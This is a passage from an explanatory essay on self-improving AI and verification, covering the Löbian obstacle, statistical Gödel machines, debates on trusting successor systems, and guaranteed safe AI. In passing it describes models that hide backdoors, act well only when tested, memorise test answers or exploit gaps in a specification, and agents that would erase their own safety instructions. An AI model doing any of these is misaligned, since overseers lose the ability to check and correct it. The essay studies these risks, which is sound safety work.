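With a budget of δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. For each attempt, the machine freezes the candidate, reserves the share αₖ and only then tests both programs on freshly drawn tasks. It adopts the candidate only if a useless one would have had at most an αₖ chance of passing. The probability of ever adopting a useless candidate is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ, so with a probability of at least 95%, every change the machine accepts is an improvement.

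This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from proof, which was a total risk that doesn't grow with every self-modification. The evidence needed also grows slowly with the number of attempts. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, if a candidate is truly 5 percentage points better, about 9,500 paired tests are enough for a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 54,000 are enough on the billionth. The number of rewrites alone, even Fallenstein's billion, therefore doesn't make testing hopeless.

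But the guarantee covers only the average score. A rewrite could raise that average by 5 points and also delete all of a user's files on one task in a million. It would still meet the machine's standard for acceptance, and it would take about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks that differ from the ones in the test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats this as a question that the Gödel machine left open: whether an agent still performs well on new data after modifying itself.

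Wu and colleagues don't promise that the machine will find improvements or reach the best possible program. A machine that rejected every proposal would satisfy their bound. They keep the tests, the data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that the machine can't change, and a new verifier needs a separate justification. This design avoids Löb's theorem because the machine's designers vouch for its current verifier, so the machine never has to approve a new version of it.

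Wu and colleagues simulated a simple rule for replacing numerical integration programs, which was to adopt any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks. Within 40 rounds at one accuracy setting, 76.5% of 2,000 runs had accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. They also tried their own method on an image classifier, where it accepted one update and rejected the next. This shows that the method can be carried out, but two attempts are far too few to check its error rate.

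The method builds on work in medicine by Feng and colleagues, who in 2021 studied how to approve successive versions of a model that predicts patients' outcomes. One danger was that each version could be slightly worse than the last and still be approved. If a rule tolerates a loss of one percentage point each time, 20 approvals can add up to a loss of 20 points. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring each new program to be strictly better than the one in use.

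Wu and colleagues describe two systems from 2026 that go further. Safe Harness provides guarantees for runs of limited length and separates the difficulty of finding improvements from the difficulty of certifying them. SEA adds a fixed error budget to a larger agent whose own changes can alter the tasks it faces. Each of its statistical tests is well established, but its designer has not proved that they remain safe when combined in this way.

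## How far the results apply to systems that are built

Existing self-improving systems change themselves based on test results, not proofs, so most theorems about proof-based agents don't describe them. To judge whether a result applies to a particular system, you can ask whether the system's goal is stated formally, whether it has a correct description of the laws of its environment, whether it can find the proofs it needs in a reasonable time, and whether its successor acts only on proofs.

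### A hospital's software agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent based on a large language model to improve the software that schedules its operations. The agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, and it can edit its own instructions and tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine could. The table compares this case with the two registers and with a much narrower job, replacing the routine that sorts patients by urgency. In the narrower job, the hospital's computers install a new routine only after a proof checker accepts a proof that it works.

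| Question | Two registers | Scheduling agent | Sorting routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal goal? | Yes, a sum of 8 and a product of 12 | No, only a request in English and whatever the model learned in training | Yes, the same patients in order of urgency |
| Known environment? | Yes | In part, since it can read the code but can't foresee emergencies | Yes, the rules of the programming language |
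| Proofs in reasonable time? | Yes | At most for small pieces of code | Probably |
| Successor acts only on proofs? | Yes | No | Yes, for this one kind of action |

The last row matters most for the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem blocks line 3 of the parent's argument, which assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. But for the scheduling agent, the argument fails at line 1, which says that the successor has a proof for whatever it does. The computer runs any command that a new version of the agent writes, whether or not anyone has proved anything about it. The argument therefore fails before Löb's theorem applies, and the agent's builders have less reason to trust the new version than a proof-based parent would have to trust its successor.

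For the sorting routine, line 1 is true, and the hospital's engineers can vouch for the checker themselves, so nobody has to prove line 3 inside the system. The obstacle returns only if the agent is allowed to replace the checker with one it designed.

### Whether a long chain of changes needs proof

Fallenstein argued for proof because, over billions of rewrites, the chance of error in each one must be tiny. In the comments on Muehlhauser's 2013 post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Steinhardt disputed the importance of Löb's theorem. He thought MIRI hadn't considered concrete enough cases. People predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly well, and the theorem doesn't stop them. Engineers also verify complicated programs, even though no method can determine correctness for every possible program.

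Steinhardt suggested that an AI could restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify, for example by dividing the possible states of the world into a few groups. A program that fills a 100-litre tank might be replaced by a new version that runs the pump only when the level is below 90 litres, and adds at most 2 litres at a time. The levels can be divided into three ranges: below 90, from 90 to 100, and above 100. From the lowest range, one step raises the level to less than 92 litres. In the middle range the pump stays off, so the level doesn't rise. The tank therefore never overflows, and we can show this without knowing the exact level at any moment.

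Fallenstein replied that this works only for someone who knows what the new program does. A self-improving AI has to approve a program that will write another program, and so on. The millionth may rest on design principles that nobody alive understands. Approving the first one means arguing that each program reasons correctly about the next, which is where Löb's theorem applies. Fallenstein also thought that Steinhardt was using this argument himself, since Steinhardt had proposed that every modification come with a proof of its safety and had assumed that a modification with such a proof would be safe.

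The evidence from human reasoning is harder to weigh. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his own brain making billions of small changes to itself. Either its values would drift, or it would stop because it couldn't be confident enough about the next change. Steinhardt broadly accepted Fallenstein's summary of his view: even if human reasoning isn't safe enough for this, its existence suggests that a similar kind of reasoning might be safe and also avoid Löb's theorem. Nobody in the exchange could describe such reasoning.

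In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein argued that human values seem stable partly because humans change so little. People take up environmentalism or abandon it, but nobody becomes a "triangularist" who feels morally bound to make all everyday tools triangular. Muehlhauser gave the example of his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which as far as anyone knows involved no significant change to his brain's core algorithms. A program that can rewrite its own core algorithms could change much more.

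Muehlhauser's post had praised Christiano's work on probabilistic logic, and Christiano agreed that the post overstated the work's significance. But he pointed out that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People reason this way all the time, but that doesn't explain how such reasoning works. Christiano's claim is more modest than Fallenstein's, and Steinhardt's examples don't count against it.

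Statistical and proof-based methods also overlap more than this exchange suggests. Steinhardt's preferred tool was the martingale. A close relative, the supermartingale, is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next. Suppose such a quantity is never negative, starts at 0.01, and must reach 1 before an accident can happen. The chance of an accident is then at most 1%, however long the system runs. But showing that the quantity doesn't rise on average from any state the system might reach requires a proof about a model of the system. For a chain of rewrites, that proof would have to cover programs that nobody has written yet.

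### Learned systems in a finite universe

A broader objection is that successful AI systems don't reason by formal proof. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the field's recent success to its move from logic to statistical learning, and argues that requiring logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently. He also calls the certainty an illusion, because a proof about the outside world starts from assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's own memory is reliable. He would rather estimate the risk of failure and reduce it.

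Fallenstein had already conceded much of this in 2013, saying that a realistic AI wouldn't prove that its actions lead to good outcomes and would use logic as one tool among several. Such an AI might prove that its image-recognition program always finishes within a certain number of steps, but rely on experience for the assumptions under which the program recognises images correctly. Fallenstein made an exception for the code that checks future rewrites, because a system can recover from a misread image but perhaps not from a rewrite that changes its goals.

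Hibbard also argues that the obstacle applies to theories about infinite sets, and that the universe is finite. He estimates that it has at most 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. In a finite domain, a program can settle any statement by checking every case. For example, in arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where counting past 2 returns to 0, there are only nine sums of two numbers. Three of them, 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, show that for every x there is a y with x + y = 0. The theory of such a domain is consistent, and every statement in its language can be proved or disproved.

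But checking every case is infeasible for anything the size of a real machine, since a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to search for proofs and might not find them. He can see from outside that the agent's theory is consistent, but the parent has to show that its successor's proofs are right without having seen them. So assuming a finite universe removes Löb's theorem from the argument but doesn't give the parent a practical way to prove line 3.

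### Trust in a system that doesn't use proofs

By 2024, Demski had lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling, because results that use probability seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought that trying to prove each action safe was a mistake. He preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole, and then show that the system would preserve them if it could change itself.

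Demski considers this worth doing even if nobody plans to let the AI modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are effectively in a fight with it and must keep denying it that chance. Suppose the hospital has instructed its agent to ask before deleting records, and the agent would erase that instruction if it could edit the file containing it. Protecting the records then depends on the file's access settings never failing. This problem concerns what the agent would choose to do, so it can arise whatever the answers to the four questions are.

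The problem therefore applies to systems that are built much better than the theorems do. The theorems about updateless decision theory assume an agent that calculates expected utilities, and nobody has written down a utility function for a language model. Demski thinks it will be a long time before tiling results give practical advice that isn't already obvious. He can imagine researchers completely solving the problem of trust between AIs whose values are fully specified, without learning much about how humans can trust an AI.

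### A top level that never changes

A reader of Demski's research proposal suggested keeping the learning algorithm fixed, while whatever it learned could become very powerful. Present-day language models roughly fit this description, because training changes billions of numbers inside the model but not the procedure that changes them. Such a system never has to approve a new learning algorithm, so it never has to prove that one is trustworthy.

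Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm that training produces, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Knowing what the learning would eventually converge to wouldn't help, because convergence takes too long. The reader answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would have to show that any such parts stay contained, but doubted that people would work out within two decades how to train a system like that.

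Hibbard's own design shows why a fixed level is hard to protect. He excludes every action that would directly modify the agent's main program, but the agent could still get another machine to make the change, as it could if its goal were hard-wired. Hibbard concludes that designers have to remove the agent's motive for changing its program, which is the problem Demski is working on.

A fixed level is easier to defend when people control it and the system can't reach it, as with the protected tests in Wu and colleagues' statistical Gödel machine. But people must then approve every change to it themselves.

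### How developers approve a new model

When a company replaces one language model with another, its staff decide whether the new one is acceptable. In the terms used here, the company is the parent, and its criterion of action is a judgement about evidence. Nobody expects the old model to prove that the new one is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual evidence as independent testing and red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. If they succeed, the developer can correct the model or hold it back.

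Some argue that testing a system can't justify high confidence in its safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer can hide a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

Even a long, honestly run test is weaker evidence than it might seem. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without any. The inference also stops holding if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

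Engineers can get stronger bounds by combining parts. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If fog blinds both, their failures aren't independent, and the true rate could be far higher.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It can rest on tests, proofs or both. The people who judge it are outside the system, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from accepting it. But if a company let its current model design the tests for the next one, or write the safety case, the company's decision would depend on whether the current model was right about its successor, and its staff would have to trust reasoning they hadn't checked.

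### Guaranteed safe AI

For systems that could do great harm, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

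The guarantee can be a formal proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as the verifier does more computing. The last kind is much weaker because, like the long-run guarantees of logical induction, it can hold without anyone knowing how accurate the estimate is when they need it.

The approach closely resembles the 2013 draft's division between an untrusted proposer and a trusted verifier, with a learned system as the proposer. Its specification corresponds to "∅ or G", and its world model to the part of T that describes the world. As long as people choose the verifier and keep it fixed, the system never has to prove that its own proofs are right.

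Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering knowledge later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is helpful, but bridge engineers had measured the strength of steel and the weight of traffic, while an AI that acts among people needs a model of a much less predictable environment.

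The main objection is that nobody has proved that the world model or the specification is correct. Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and the verifier has proved that the pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams an hour. The world model assumes that each millilitre in the syringe contains 1 milligram, the concentration on the label. If a nurse loads a syringe that is ten times as strong, the pump can deliver 50 milligrams an hour. The proof is still valid because it is about the model. The specification could also be wrong, since 5 milligrams an hour might be too much for a child.

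Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a cautious world model, one that allows for more possibilities than are likely to occur. The model of the pump could allow for syringes of up to ten times the labelled strength. The verifier would then have to limit the pump to half a millilitre an hour, and a patient with a correctly filled syringe would get at most half a milligram an hour. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful, and with a cautious enough model the verifier would permit nothing but the null outcome.

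They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, because terms like "harm" and "cause" are hard to define. This helps if the specifications have different faults, but if they all overlook the same danger, the verifier will approve a system that causes it.

### From a gatekeeper to verified software

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, began the programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

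Dalrymple later cancelled the part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and verification. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

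The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. There is good evidence that such software can work. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

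The proofs now concern software that an AI can help to write, such as a firewall, rather than an AI's actions in the world, which a gatekeeper would have judged. A firewall has a fairly precise specification and interacts mostly with other software, so the answers to the four questions are much more favourable for it than for an AI that runs a hospital. Success with firewalls would show that AI can help people build dependable software, but would be little evidence that anybody can verify a general-purpose AI. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems before the programme ends in late 2027.

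### The cost of a proof

In 2013 Muehlhauser worried about how much human labour verification takes. Verifying part of an Intel processor, for example, had taken about twenty person-years. Fallenstein expected future AIs to take over this work, since they wouldn't get tired of writing out long chains of boring lemmas.

Part of that prediction has come true. Ammann's reading list includes systems that write formal proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiads. She also cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. But that test measured how fast an AI can write code, and Ammann is concerned that the ability to verify code hasn't kept pace. The effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system. Her programme is a bet that AI will change this, and it hasn't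 yet produced its main results.

The bet relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. For some systems, an AI doesn't even need to write a complete proof itself. To show that a power grid will settle after a disturbance, it can look for a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is stable, as the ordinals fall in a Goodstein sequence. Finding that quantity may take a trained neural network, but a much simpler program can check that it always falls. Ammann's list of such certificates includes supermartingales, which are related to Steinhardt's martingales.

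Cheating is also harder with a proof checker than with a set of tests. Suppose the hospital tests a new sorting routine on 100 lists of patients. An AI that knows the lists could store the 100 correct answers and pass without sorting anything. A proof has to cover every possible list, so storing those answers would not work.

But the checker enforces only what the specification requires. If the hospital requires a list in order of urgency but forgets to require that it contain the same patients as the original, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass. Even if the specification covers both, a routine could sort the patients correctly, send their names to another computer, and still have a valid proof, because nobody specified where the names may go.

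Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants better tools for people to examine these. One proposal is to monitor a system while it runs and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the world model. In the pump example, a sensor that measured the drug's concentration could catch the wrong syringe, but only if somebody had thought to measure the concentration and the sensor worked.

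Ammann also wants AI to help people write the specifications, which would make the proposer and verifier less separate. She assumes that AI can speed up this work without people having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. If the hospital's agent drafts the requirements for its own sorting routine, it could leave out the one about patients' names. Even if the checker worked perfectly, a person would still have to notice the omission.
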